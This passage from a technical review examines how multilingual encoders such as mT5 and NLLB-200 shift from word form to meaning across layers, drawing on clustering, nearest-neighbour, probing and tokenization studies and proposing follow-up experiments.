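Other measurements also show translations becoming more alike with depth in the encoder, as the mT5 clusters do. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) found this in NLLB-200, a translation model. But two studies of mT5 itself found that the embedding layer already places many translations near each other and that the grammatical forms of words can still be recovered from the top of the encoder, which doesn't fit a simple move from form to meaning.

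These studies measured distances between chosen words, nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, or the accuracy of probes, and none of them formed clusters. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from those differences in method.

### Translations draw together in NLLB-200's encoder

Meta built NLLB-200, short for "No Language Left Behind", to translate directly between 200 languages. Mathewson studied a version with 600 million parameters, close in size to mT5-base. Its encoder has 12 blocks, like mT5-base's, and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. Unlike mT5 before fine-tuning, NLLB-200 was trained on pairs of translated sentences, so the closest comparison is the mT5 that Mousi and colleagues fine-tuned on translation.

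The test words came from the Swadesh list, a set of basic meanings such as "water", "dog" and "night" that linguists use to compare languages. Mathewson took 101 of these concepts in 135 languages, which gives 13,635 vectors. In one setup, the model received each word alone. In the other, it received each word in the same English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", so the German word for "dog" gave "I saw a Hund near the river". Only the tokens of the test word went into its vector.

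Mathewson then split every vector into four parts:

e(c, l) = ē + μ(c) + λ(l) + ε(c, l)

Here e(c, l) is the vector for concept c in language l, and ē is the average of all the vectors. The concept part μ(c) is the average for one concept over all languages, minus ē. The language shift λ(l) is the average for one language over all concepts, minus ē. The residual ε(c, l) is what remains. If the residuals were all zero, adding the same fixed vector to any English word's vector would give the vector of its German translation.

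A second measure compares two distances:

ratio = (average distance between concepts) / (average distance between translations)

The numerator measures the distance between the average vectors of different concepts, and the denominator measures the distance between the words for one concept across languages. Distance is one minus cosine similarity. When Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language, the ratio was 1.01, so a value near 1 means vectors hardly group by concept. The table gives the results for the encoder's last block.

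| | Word alone | Word in the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variation due to the language shift | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Residual | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Ratio, original vectors | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Ratio after subtracting each language's average | 2.46 | 2.69 |

For words alone, the original vectors barely grouped by concept, but they did so clearly once Mathewson subtracted each language's average. Part of the gain has nothing to do with language, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting only the overall average ē from every vector raised the ratio from 1.15 to 1.76, a little under half of the total increase. Shared spelling doesn't explain the rest, since the ratio rose even further, to 2.60, among pairs of languages with different scripts.

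The input may also partly explain the language shift. NLLB-200, unlike mT5, receives a tag that names the source language, and when a word stands alone, this tag makes up a large part of the encoder's input.

A large language shift would lower COLAP by pulling the languages into separate clusters, but it would leave CALIGN unchanged because it moves all the words of a language together. This could explain why alignment rose in mT5's decoder after translation training while the languages shared few clusters. Subtracting each language's average from the decoder's activations and recomputing COLAP would test this explanation.

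### Similarity by layer in NLLB-200

To compare layers, Mathewson used 39 of the languages and only the words in the English sentence. Mathewson numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, so "layer 0" is the output of the first block, not the embedding layer. The average cosine similarity between translations was 0.35 after the first block, rose to 0.86 after the eleventh (numbered 10), and fell to 0.80 after the twelfth.

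Cosine similarity between translations can rise just because all vectors move towards a common direction, which also makes unrelated words more similar. The distances in the upper half of the encoder help rule this out.

| Block (Mathewson's number) | Distance between translations | Distance between concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th (6) | 0.240 | 0.466 | 1.94 |
| 11th (10) | 0.136 | 0.462 | 3.40 |
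| 12th (11) | 0.198 | 0.680 | 3.43 |

(The ratios here follow from the two distances, without subtracting language averages.)

Between the seventh and eleventh blocks, translations moved 43% closer together while different concepts stayed as far apart as before. If all the vectors had drifted closer together, both distances would have shrunk. These blocks therefore make the vectors depend more on the concept and less on the language, which agrees with the rise in CALIGN in mT5's encoder.

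In the last block, both distances grew by almost half, so the ratio hardly changed. Words for one concept became less similar to each other, but they were about as easy to distinguish from words for other concepts as before. Similarity fell by 0.15 for pronouns and by 0.09 for verbs, but for nouns such as "rain" and "dog" it was highest in the last block, at 0.95 to 0.96. Mathewson suggests that the encoder brings out grammatical details, such as person and number, that the decoder needs for translation. Similarity can therefore dip near the top of the encoder, even though the encoder produces no words itself.

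The English sentence could also have contributed to this pattern. It reads normally with a noun ("I saw a dog near the river") but not with a pronoun ("I saw a we near the river"), which may explain the odd results for pronouns and verbs. Running the layers on the words without the sentence would separate the two explanations.

The sentence also raises similarity in general, because every test word has the same neighbours and attention adds much the same information to each. At the last block, after a correction for directions that all the vectors share, average similarity was 0.58 in the sentence and 0.45 for words alone. The concepts ranked similarly in both setups, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of the rise from 0.35 to 0.86 could come from the growing influence of the shared context. This is less of a worry after the seventh block, because a shared context should also bring different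 concepts closer, which did not happen.

Translations could have low similarity after the first block because of a language shift, even if the encoder already arranges words within each language by meaning. The low similarity therefore does not show that the encoder groups words by spelling there. Mathewson also did not measure the decoder, so the study cannot show whether the low alignment in mT5's decoder is typical.

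### How much does spelling still matter?

Mathewson tested the effect of spelling at the last block. Across 92 languages in Latin script, how alike a concept's words are spelled explained only 1.2% of the variation in similarity from concept to concept. The type of concept explained 25.4% across all 135 languages. Average similarity was 0.77 for words for people, 0.72 for words for nature, and 0.45 for pronouns.

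The basic words mostly look different from one language to the next, so spelling can have little effect on how similar their vectors are. International words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" look about twice as alike across languages, and their vectors were more similar, at 0.89 compared with 0.80 for the basic words. So shared form can still make vectors more similar at the top of the encoder.

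Languages with similar vocabularies tend to have similar activations. In *mPLM-Sim*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations in each of 500 sentences and compared them with those of the sentence's translations, which gave a similarity score for every pair among 32 languages. They compared these scores with several measures from linguistics, including one based on the number of letter changes needed to turn one language's text into the other's. This spelling measure had the highest correlation with the scores, at 0.63 in the encoder of mT5-base and 0.72 in that of a larger NLLB-200 model.

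Lin and colleagues used the best layer for each language, so these correlations do not show where in the encoder spelling matters most. They published a layer-by-layer curve only for Glot500, an encoder-only model, where the correlation with spelling was highest at the lowest layer and fell with depth, as the lexical account predicts. But languages with similar spelling are often related and have similar grammar, so spelling may not be the cause.

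Mathewson's results for colour words, by contrast, suggest some order by meaning in the early layers. In 1969, the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire basic colour words in a rough order, with black and white first, then red, and pink and orange among the last. Mathewson averaged the vectors for each colour over all 135 languages and found the direction along which these averages differ most. The colours lay along it in nearly Berlin and Kay's order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 after the first block and 0.93 after the last.

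The analysis contained only colour words, so this result doesn't show that colours already form a group after the first block. Individual languages also vary widely around the averages. "Black" and "white" are more common words than "orange", so the order could partly reflect frequency. Mathewson controlled for word length, which is related to frequency but is not a substitute for it.

### mT5's vocabulary already places translations together

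The strongest challenge to a purely lexical bottom layer comes from mT5's embedding table. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compared the token embeddings of mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) with those of XLM-R-XL, a model of similar size. It found that a token's nearest neighbours in mT5-XL are often its translations, although mT5's training included no translation pairs.

To measure how far neighbours cross between languages, they sorted tokens by their characters into writing systems, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and a few other classes, such as numbers and punctuation. They did not sort by language because it is often impossible to say which language a token belongs to. For example, "war" is both an English noun and a German verb form. For a random 1% of tokens, they counted how many of these categories appeared among the 50 nearest neighbours. The average was 7.61 in mT5-XL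 and 1.64 in XLM-R-XL.

| Token | Some neighbours in mT5-XL | Some neighbours in XLM-R-XL |
|---|---|---|
| "Nike" | "Adidas"; "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script | "Adidas", "Sony", "BMW" |
| "när" (Swedish, "when") | Danish "når", Spanish "cuando", French "quand" | Swedish "där" (where), "här" (here), "för" (for) |
| "miliki" (Malay, "possess") | Spanish "tiene" (has); Chinese and Thai words for "own" | Malay "gunakan" (use), Swahili "hitaji" (need) |

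The count of categories alone would not prove much, because neighbours chosen at random would also come from many writing systems. But the neighbours in mT5 are far from random. Wen-Yi and Mimno listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each of about 45,000 tokens that several models share. On average, two sizes of mT5 had 20 to 30 of a token's 100 neighbours in common, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

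The claim that neighbours are often translations is based on examples, without an overall rate. Similar spelling could also explain some of these examples. The neighbours of "Comment" include "Kommentar" and "Komentar", which resemble it in spelling and meaning. Those of "när" include English "near", and those of "miliki" include the fragment "ilki". Matches across scripts, such as the Chinese and Thai words for "own", are better evidence because similar spelling cannot explain them.

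Information about writing systems is still present in mT5-XL. On a balanced set of tokens, a simple classifier predicted whether a token belonged to a particular category with 93.3% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average accuracy for XLM-R-XL was 99.2%.

Wen-Yi and Mimno do not know why the two models differ. The models have different training, architectures and data, and separating the effects of these differences would require training new models. Wen-Yi and Mimno did test whether common tokens have more varied neighbours than rare ones in mT5-XL, and found no correlation.

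These results may not hold for the mT5 clusters, which come from mT5-base. If two sizes of mT5 share only 20 to 30 of 100 neighbours, mT5-base could place translations together more or less often than mT5-XL. Repeating the count on mT5-base's embedding table would take little compute, since it doesn't require running the model on any text.

### From vocabulary entries to words in a sentence

The embedding study also used a different unit, comparing vocabulary entries, whereas the clustering studies compare words from real sentences. Many of those words consist of several tokens. Only about 40% of mT5's vocabulary entries appear in the multilingual dictionaries that Wen-Yi and Mimno checked, and the rest include many word fragments. Averaging the vectors of fragments can produce suffix groups at layer 0 even if the whole-word entries are arranged by meaning.

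Researchers could test this by dividing the words at layer 0 into those with their own vocabulary entry and those the tokenizer splits, then clustering each set. If the entries explain the translations and the fragments explain the suffix groups, the whole words should form more semantic clusters than the split words.

*LayAlign* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about connecting the encoder of the same size of model, mT5-XL, to an English-centred language model. It also compares words in context, using one Chinese sentence and its English translation. After the first of the encoder's 24 blocks, most word pairs had low cosine similarity, though a few, such as the words for "five" and "new", matched better. Many more pairs matched after the last block, but the words for "new" and "site" were more similar after block 12 than after the last block.

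This sentence pair is only one example, but it shows that a translation can be a word's nearest neighbour without being very similar to it. Suppose a Chinese word has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its English translation and less than 0.2 with every other token. The translation is then its nearest neighbour out of 250,000 entries, even though 0.3 is low. A later layer could raise the similarity to 0.8 without changing which word is nearest, so counting nearest neighbours would not reflect the increase.

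Ruan and colleagues also found that activations become steadily less similar to the embedding layer with depth. So it is unclear whether the matching groups at the top of the encoder develop from the translations in the vocabulary or whether the blocks form them mostly from scratch.

### Grammatical form remains readable at the top

If deeper layers replaced form with meaning, probes should identify a word's form less accurately there. Dang and colleagues tested this for grammatical form in mT5-base, the version that Mousi and colleagues clustered. They trained probes to identify a word's number, tense, gender or case, with 43 tasks across 17 languages. They trained each probe on 2,000 examples and tested it on 200 others. Their baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They also tested ByT5, a relative of mT5 that reads text as single bytes, which correspond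 to letters in English.

The table gives the average accuracy at the last layer.

| Property | mT5 | ByT5 | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 93.8% | 93.6% | 88.2% |
| Tense | 80.3% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| Gender | 76.9% | 85.2% | 77.6% |
| Case | 71.5% | 69.2% | 55.5% |
| All 43 tasks | 82.6% | 82.9% | 77.5% |

In English, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Hebrew and Basque, accuracy was high from the start and changed little across layers. In the other languages, it rose towards the middle of the encoder and then dipped slightly. Dang and colleagues conclude that the middle and late layers represent morphology best. Mousi and colleagues instead associate morphology mainly with the lower layers, because they found suffix clusters there.

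These findings are compatible, because a probe can detect a property that no longer dominates the distances between words. But the probe results rule out the stronger claim that the encoder discards a word's grammatical form as it builds a representation of the word's meaning.

Some of the individual scores behind the averages are oddly low. mT5 scored 13.0% on Hindi case, which has two categories, so guessing would get about half right, and 8.5% on Russian gender, which has three. Scores so far below chance suggest a fault in the test, such as mismatched labels. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary. Correcting such faults would probably raise the average, and 22 of the 43 mT5 scores are already 92% or higher.

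A larger uncertainty is whether the probes detect spelling or only grammar. Number and case are grammatical properties, and the encoder could represent "plural" without keeping the letter "s". It could also infer some properties from the rest of the sentence. mT5's largest advantage over fastText, 16 percentage points, was on case, which depends on a word's role in the sentence. The results are therefore good evidence that grammar persists but weaker evidence that spelling does. Training a probe to predict a word's last three letters at every layer would test spelling directly.

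Dang and colleagues also compared two ways of representing a word split into several tokens. Using only the last token gave 82.6% accuracy, and averaging all the tokens gave 75.3%. The last token often contains the word's ending, which averaging dilutes. Dalvi and colleagues used averages for their BERT clusters, so some grammatical groups could be easier to find with the last token instead. The type of probe made less difference. A linear probe reached 80.4%, so a fairly simple calculation can recover most of this information.

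The layer at which form becomes readable depends on how the model splits text into tokens. In ByT5, the last token of "houses" is the byte for "s", which has the same embedding in "houses" and "bus". Accuracy rose considerably after the first block, which can combine neighbouring bytes. mT5's vocabulary contains longer pieces, and its embedding layer scored higher than ByT5's. By the last layer, the two models were nearly equal.

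### How all three results can hold at once

Nearest neighbours, clusters and probes can give different answers about the very same vectors. Take eight words, four English and four Spanish, and give each three coordinates:

- The first is 4 for the adverbs "quickly", "warmly", "rápidamente" and "cálidamente", and 0 for the adjectives "quick", "warm", "rápido" and "cálido".
- The second is 1 for the words about speed and 0 for the words about warmth.
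- The third is 0.5 for Spanish and 0 for English.

"Quickly" is then at (4, 1, 0) and "rápidamente" at (4, 1, 0.5). "Quickly" is 0.5 away from "rápidamente", 1 away from "warmly" and 4 away from "quick". Every word's nearest neighbour is its translation, so someone studying nearest neighbours would describe this layer as organised by meaning across languages.

K-means with two clusters would give a different description of it. The table gives W, the within-cluster sum of squares, for three ways of dividing the words into two groups.

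| Grouping | W |
|---|---|
| Adverbs and adjectives | 2.5 |
| Speed and warmth | 32.5 |
| English and Spanish | 34 |

The best two clusters separate words by their endings. With four clusters, the best grouping puts each word with its translation, with a W of 0.5. A probe could recover all three properties. So this layer counts as lexical, semantic or both, depending on the method and the number of clusters.

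Real layers have many more words and dimensions. The studies also examined different vectors, which came from models of different sizes and represented different things.

| Study | Model | What each vector represents | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousi and colleagues | mT5-base | A word in a sentence | Which words form groups |
| Mathewson | NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | A basic word, alone or in one English sentence | Distances between translations and between concepts |
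| Wen-Yi and Mimno | mT5-XL | A vocabulary entry | Which entries lie nearest |
| Dang and colleagues | mT5-base | The last token of a word in a sentence | Whether a probe can read grammatical form |

The studies also use "meaning" in different senses. Mathewson tested whether words for "water" in different languages lie close together, whereas a semantic cluster in mT5 usually contains different words on one topic, such as colours. An encoder that matched each word to its translation but scattered the colours among other words could do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

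Still, good matches between translations put some limits on how differently two languages can group their words. For any two English words and their German translations,

|d(red, blue) − d(rot, blau)| ≤ d(red, rot) + d(blue, blau)

where d is the distance between two vectors. If translations lie very close together, the right side is small, and the distances inside English must nearly equal those inside German. Clusters formed separately in the two languages should then match. At layer 0 of mT5-base, fewer clusters matched than in the deeper layers. Either translations are not close enough there to force a match, or averaging the pieces of words moves them apart. Measuring all four distances in mT5-base, for the same words at every layer, would help to distinguish these explanations.

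### Newer encoder-decoders

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published clustering study of a newer multilingual encoder-decoder such as T5Gemma 2. Google DeepMind released the T5Gemma 2 models in late 2025, in sizes from 270 million to 4 billion parameters each for the encoder and decoder. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark scores and compares design choices, but does not analyse what the models' layers represent.

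Some tools for such work exist. *T5Gemma 2 Sparse Autoencoders (All 36 Layers)*, by the developer mindchain, describes sparse autoencoders for the model's attention outputs, trained on 1,500 text samples. About a third of the 4,096 features are active at a time, which is a lot for a method meant to describe each token with only a few.

T5Gemma 2 would be a useful test because its design differs from mT5's in ways that could change the layer pattern. Zhang and colleagues initialised both its encoder and decoder from Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, and then trained them on about 2 trillion tokens of gap-filling and related tasks. The encoder's top layers therefore began as layers that predict the next token. If they are still partly specialised for that, alignment between languages might peak in the middle of the encoder instead of near the top.

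T5Gemma 2's decoder could also differ from mT5's, which has separate weights for self-attention and cross-attention. T5Gemma 2 merges the two, so the same weights compute keys and values from the encoder's output and from the decoder's own activations. This might favour decoder activations that resemble the encoder's, and more of the decoder's clusters might then align across languages than the 3% or less in base mT5.

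## Why would word form dominate early layers and meaning later ones?

Three causes probably combine. Tokenizers split words into shared pieces, so words with the same ending start out with similar vectors. Attention then adds information from the rest of the sentence, which separates the senses of a word. Training also favours activations that help predict missing words, and meaning and grammar usually help with that more than spelling does.

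Experiments support all three effects, but most used decoder-only models, and none counted lexical and semantic clusters in mT5. The evidence is strongest for the effects of splitting on the bottom layers and of the training task on the top layers. It is weaker for why different words, such as the colours, group by topic.

### Shared pieces make words start out alike

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) gives the example of "directing", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "direct" and "ing". As with "quickly" and "warmly", averaging the pieces at layer 0 brings "directing" closer to other verbs that split into a stem and "ing".

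To see how much this matters, suppose every token has a vector of length 1 and the vectors are all at right angles to each other, as random 768-dimensional vectors nearly are. The table gives the squared distance, which k-means uses, between two words with unrelated meanings.

| The two words | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Both have their own token | 2 |
| One has its own token, the other splits in two | 1.5 |
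| Both split in two, with no shared piece | 1 |
| Both split in two, with the same ending | 0.5 |

Two unsplit words would need a cosine similarity of 0.75 to be as close as two unrelated words with the same ending. Splitting also brings words closer when they share no pieces, because averaging the pieces' vectors produces a shorter vector. Some clusters at layer 0 could therefore consist of split words with little else in common.

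Trained embeddings are not at right angles to each other, so the real distances differ. But the calculation does not depend on training, so an mT5 with random weights should already form suffix clusters, but not colour clusters, at layer 0. Sajjad and colleagues likewise link the many letter-string clusters in the lower layers of multilingual models to aggressive splitting of words.

### Early blocks assemble the pieces into words

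The lower blocks of a language model combine the pieces of a word, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

When "directing" is split into "direct" and "ing", attention first brings information from "direct" to "ing". Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece of a split word attends more to the tokens before it than an unsplit word does in layers 1 and 2, but less in later layers. The feed-forward network then adds a vector that points towards the whole word. After that, attention to other words can give "directing" different representations in "directing traffic" and "directing a film".

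To check when the whole word becomes available, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation of its last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model usually repeated it correctly when the activation was taken after three to five layers, but for 23% of multi-token words it never did.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the steps with activation patching, which involves copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring the effect. They artificially split words that have their own token in Llama 2 and compared the result with the unsplit word. For example, "po" and "or" combined well into "poor", but "err" and "or" combined badly into "error". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference has to come from the first piece, through attention.

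Across about 6,400 such pairs, copying the attention output of the second block moved the result 53% of the way to the other word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention therefore carries the information from piece to piece, and the feed-forward network combines it. Kaplan and colleagues describe this combining step as looking a word up in an inner lexicon. But when Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, the word emerged gradually, with no threshold, which doesn't fit a lookup well.

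All twelve models tested used the same two steps, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In mT5's encoder, that would be at most the first four of 12 blocks. Models that use the relative distance between tokens mostly finished in one to five layers, while those that learn a vector for each absolute position took five to ten. mT5 uses relative distances and BERT uses absolute positions, so suffix clusters that come from splitting should fade in an earlier layer in mT5 than in BERT.

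A model can also fail to combine a word's pieces, which could preserve suffix clusters. Llama 2 treated "ad" + "vanced" almost like the unsplit word, but after "advance" + "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had begun a new word. In such cases, the vector for the ending might still dominate in higher layers.

This is strong evidence about how decoder-only models assemble words, but it does not transfer directly to mT5. Decoder-only models process text from left to right, so only the last piece of a word can attend to all the others, whereas every piece can do so in mT5's encoder. Busigin and Pinter also had to leave out words that have no token of their own, which are the words most likely to form suffix clusters.

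### What happens when only the tokenizer changes?

If splitting delays word meaning, a tokenizer that splits less should let languages match at lower layers. *Alignment without Transfer*, from November 2026, tests this. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 decoder-only models with 1 billion parameters, each on one or two languages, and varied only the tokenizer. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, built from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more entries for each and splits words less.

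They measured alignment in the bilingual models, which combined English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity, at one layer, between sentence i in the first language and sentence j in the second. For n translated pairs, the score is

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ 𝕀( Sᵢᵢ > Sᵢⱼ and Sᵢᵢ > Sⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i )

A score of 0.9 means that in 90% of the pairs, the two sentences are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language.

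The models have 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Alignment between English and German first reached 0.9 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, layer 12 with the 20-language tokenizer, layer 11 with the five-language tokenizer and layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer. Most of the improvement from using tokenizers for fewer languages was in layers 0 to 8, and layers 9 to 15 were already well aligned when the 419-language tokenizer was used. Heavy splitting therefore seems to delay alignment without preventing it. It can help explain why lower layers match poorly, but not why higher layers match well.

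French and Chinese were exceptions, as French changed little between the 20- and five-language tokenizers and Chinese alignment fell from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Models whose tokenizers split words less were also trained on more text for the same number of tokens, which made them better overall. About three quarters of the effect on alignment remained after a statistical correction for model quality. Each configuration was trained only once.

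Less splitting also led the languages to share more of the neurons that hold facts. The researchers switched off 100 neurons tied to a fact in one language and measured the damage in the other, as a ratio to the damage from switching off that other language's own neurons. With the 419-language tokenizer, this ratio was 0.34 in French and 0.10 in Arabic. With the two-language tokenizer, French reached 0.56 and Arabic 0.33. But the benefit of training on a second language changed by less than half a percentage point.

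The experiment leaves an ambiguity that matters for mT5, because a new vocabulary changes both how finely words are split and which pieces two languages share. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) isolates the effect of sharing by controlling which tokens two languages share. When the languages shared 500 tokens with dissimilar meanings, those tokens became aligned in the embedding space just because they were shared. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) reports that sharing embeddings between Dutch and English made words with the same spelling easier to predict whether or not they had the same meaning, mostly because such words are more frequent.

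Shared pieces can therefore produce matches based on form, but models can arrange meanings similarly across languages without them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares models that were each trained on a single language. English and German models scored 0.81 on CKA, which measures how similar their arrangements are, when the texts were translations of each other, and 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the texts. For English and Arabic, the scores were 0.60 and 0.21.

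### Context separates the senses of a word

At layer 0, "lamb" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the meat. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how attention separates the two meanings in Pythia, a family of decoder-only models. They used pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and measured how well the distance between the two activations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. Distance explained 15% of the variation in ratings in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 52% in a model with 410 million.

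They also found attention heads that link the ambiguous word to its clue. One head in the smallest model placed an average of 76% of its attention on words like "marinated". Disabling such heads made the model worse at separating the senses, so the heads cause at least part of that separation. In the smallest model, however, the heads were less reliable when the clue was not directly before the noun.

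*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared two uses of the same word in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, even though the next-word predictions differed most at the end. Patching showed that the late activations still determined those predictions. Distances near an output can therefore understate how well a model distinguishes two meanings.

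Some of the sentences are a poor test of this for decoder-only models, because the clue to a word's meaning comes after the word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", such a model computes its activation for "bank" without access to "river", so any difference from its activation for another "bank" must come from the words before it. mT5's encoder would not have this problem, since it can use the whole sentence.

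There is strong evidence that attention separates word senses, such as two uses of "lamb", but grouping "red" with "blue" is a different task. Context could help with this grouping too, because colour words occur next to similar nouns and attention would add similar information to each of them. Yet Vulić and colleagues found that general word meaning was clearest in the lower layers of BERT, even after averaging over many sentences, so context is unlikely to be the only source of topic groups.

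### The training task shapes the last layers

mT5 learned to fill gaps, as in "She wore a ___ dress". Replacing "dress" with "skirt" would hardly change the best guesses for the missing word, but replacing it with "address" would, although "address" is spelled more like "dress". Training therefore gives the encoder a reason to make "dress" and "skirt" similar and to keep "dress" and "address" apart. Endings are partly an exception, since they can show which grammatical form belongs in the gap.

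This argument is plausible but untested in mT5. Mousi and colleagues suggest that gap-filling may mostly require short-range relations between words, whereas translation also requires long-range ones. They did not test this suggestion either.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares models trained on translation, left-to-right language modeling, and masked language modeling, in which the model predicts hidden words as BERT does. All three models had the same source text, six-layer design and starting weights. The paper measures how much information each activation carries about the input token at its position.

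| Training task | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Translation (encoder) | Falls slightly |
| Predicting the next word | Falls sharply |
| Predicting hidden words | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

In the left-to-right model, information about the next word replaces information about the current one. The masked model first takes in context and then rebuilds the identity of the word it has to predict. The translation encoder doesn't have this second stage because its decoder makes the predictions. These patterns held for two language pairs, several amounts of data and different starting weights.

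This is strong evidence that the task determines what happens in the layers near the top. It also fits the clustering results, in which alignment dipped in the last layers of mBERT but not in those of mT5's encoder. However, the translation model had a decoder as well as a different task from the other two models, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two factors.

Voita and colleagues' translation encoder is also only a partial guide to mT5, because it has to pass on every word of the sentence, while mT5's encoder has to pass on only what helps fill the gaps. Information about individual words might therefore fade more in base mT5.

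### How the layers specialise during training

Word form has an advantage early in training because a model can use it before learning anything. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, observed this in checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual decoder-only model with 24 layers. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and collected sentences with and without each one in several languages. For each concept and language, they picked the 500 neurons whose activity best separated the two sets.

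Before training, the first layer contained more of these neurons than any other. Random weights can't encode meaning, so the neurons must have responded to words that recur in the sentences. The first layer's lead had grown by training step 1,000, but by step 100,000 the neurons had spread out, with two peaks between layer 10 and the end of the model.

The first layers had many concept neurons, but few of them represented the same concept in different languages. Shared neurons appeared mainly in layers 10 to 17, late in training, and became rarer again towards the output. Two languages eventually shared, on average, about a sixth of their top 500 neurons.

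The researchers also set a concept's neurons to their typical values and let the model generate text freely. At training step 10,000, neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes produced mostly Spanish text. At step 400,000, they produced mostly English text about earthquakes, which shows that they had come to represent the topic more than the language.

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the change to compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once for all languages. Their results fit this explanation but do not show that limited capacity is the cause, because their experiments did not vary capacity alone. BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends with over 12 times as many parameters, so if limited capacity is the cause, it must still matter at that size.

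The timing may also depend on the model. *When Meanings Meet* found that shared concept spaces in EuroLLM appeared early and then stayed fairly stable. It used a different method. EuroLLM's training data also included translations, which improved alignment most when they linked several languages directly instead of only through English.

### Experiments that could isolate each cause in an encoder-decoder

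Researchers could test the effect of splitting in mT5 without training a new model. For each adverb that has its own token, they could run the same sentence through the encoder twice, once with the adverb whole and once with it split into a stem plus "ly". If splitting causes the "-ly" clusters, the split versions should group by ending in the lower layers much more than the whole versions do. By about the fourth block, the two versions of each word should lie close together.

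Isolating the effect of tokens shared between languages would require training new models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a suitable method, which uses one tokenizer for two languages but gives the second language separate IDs for the tokens that both use. The English noun "war" and the German verb form "war" would then have different embeddings, but the text would still be split into the same tokens. One version separates all the shared tokens, another keeps 1,000 in common, and a third keeps them all. Training a small mT5 with each version would show how much COLAP and CALIGN depend on shared tokens at each layer.

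To isolate the effect of context, researchers could train an encoder-decoder whose encoder lets the pieces of a word attend to each other but not to other words, so that it can assemble words without using the rest of the sentence. If colour clusters still formed in its upper layers, they could not depend on context within the encoder.

To test the effect of the training task, the comparison by Voita and colleagues would need to be changed so that every model has an encoder and a decoder. One model would learn by filling gaps, as mT5 did, a second by translating, and a third by filling gaps and also predicting hidden words directly from the top of its encoder. If producing words makes the last layers specific to a language, alignment between languages should dip at the top of the third encoder but not the first.

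## Could the clustering method itself produce the layer pattern?

The clustering method could produce part of the layer pattern, but how much is unknown. Researchers have varied its settings and got similar curves each time. No published study appears to have run the same procedure on an mT5 with random weights, where any pattern across layers would have to come from the tokenizer, the text or the method. In other interpretability research, controls like this have weakened some findings and reversed others.

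### Checks on the settings

The layer trends that Sajjad and colleagues found held up with 600 clusters instead of 1,000 and with a second sample of news text. Mousi and colleagues got consistent patterns with 600 to 1,400 clusters, and their overall patterns also held when they varied the thresholds. For CALIGN, the percentage of clusters with a translation-equivalent cluster in the other language, they required 70% to 90% of the words to match (normally 80%) and used the 5 to 20 best translations of each word (normally 10). They also changed the minimum number of word types per cluster and the COLAP threshold.

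These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on one lucky choice of K, but they can't reveal a fault shared by all the runs. Every run used the same activations, the same distance measure and a dictionary from the same talks. If a few dimensions with very large values distort the distances at layer 12, they do so at both K = 600 and K = 1,400.

The agreement between the two studies is also weaker support than it seems, because Ward's method and k-means both minimise squared Euclidean distance within clusters. A problem with that distance would affect both methods. Mousi and colleagues write that limits on time and memory kept them from exploring other clustering algorithms.

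### Clusters with few word types

At layer 0, k-means puts all occurrences of a word in the same cluster, so with 12,000 word types and 600 clusters, each cluster holds 20 types on average. If each word is spread over three clusters in a higher layer, the average rises to 60 types, even though the sample and K are the same.

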